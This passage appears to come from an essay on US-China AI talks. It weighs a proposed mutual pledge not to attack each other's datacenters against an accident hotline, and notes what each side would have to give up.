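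The public accounts of the talks do not mention any limit on how powerful an AI either country may build, or any promise not to attack the other's datacenters. Such a promise, which Mazarr has proposed, would address the motive for attack much more directly than an accident hotline. Neither country would find it easy to make. The United States would have to give up a threat it might want if China took the lead, and China would have to give up the same threat while it was behind. A coalition about to switch on a guardian would also have to offer an excluded China more than a promise not to bomb it.
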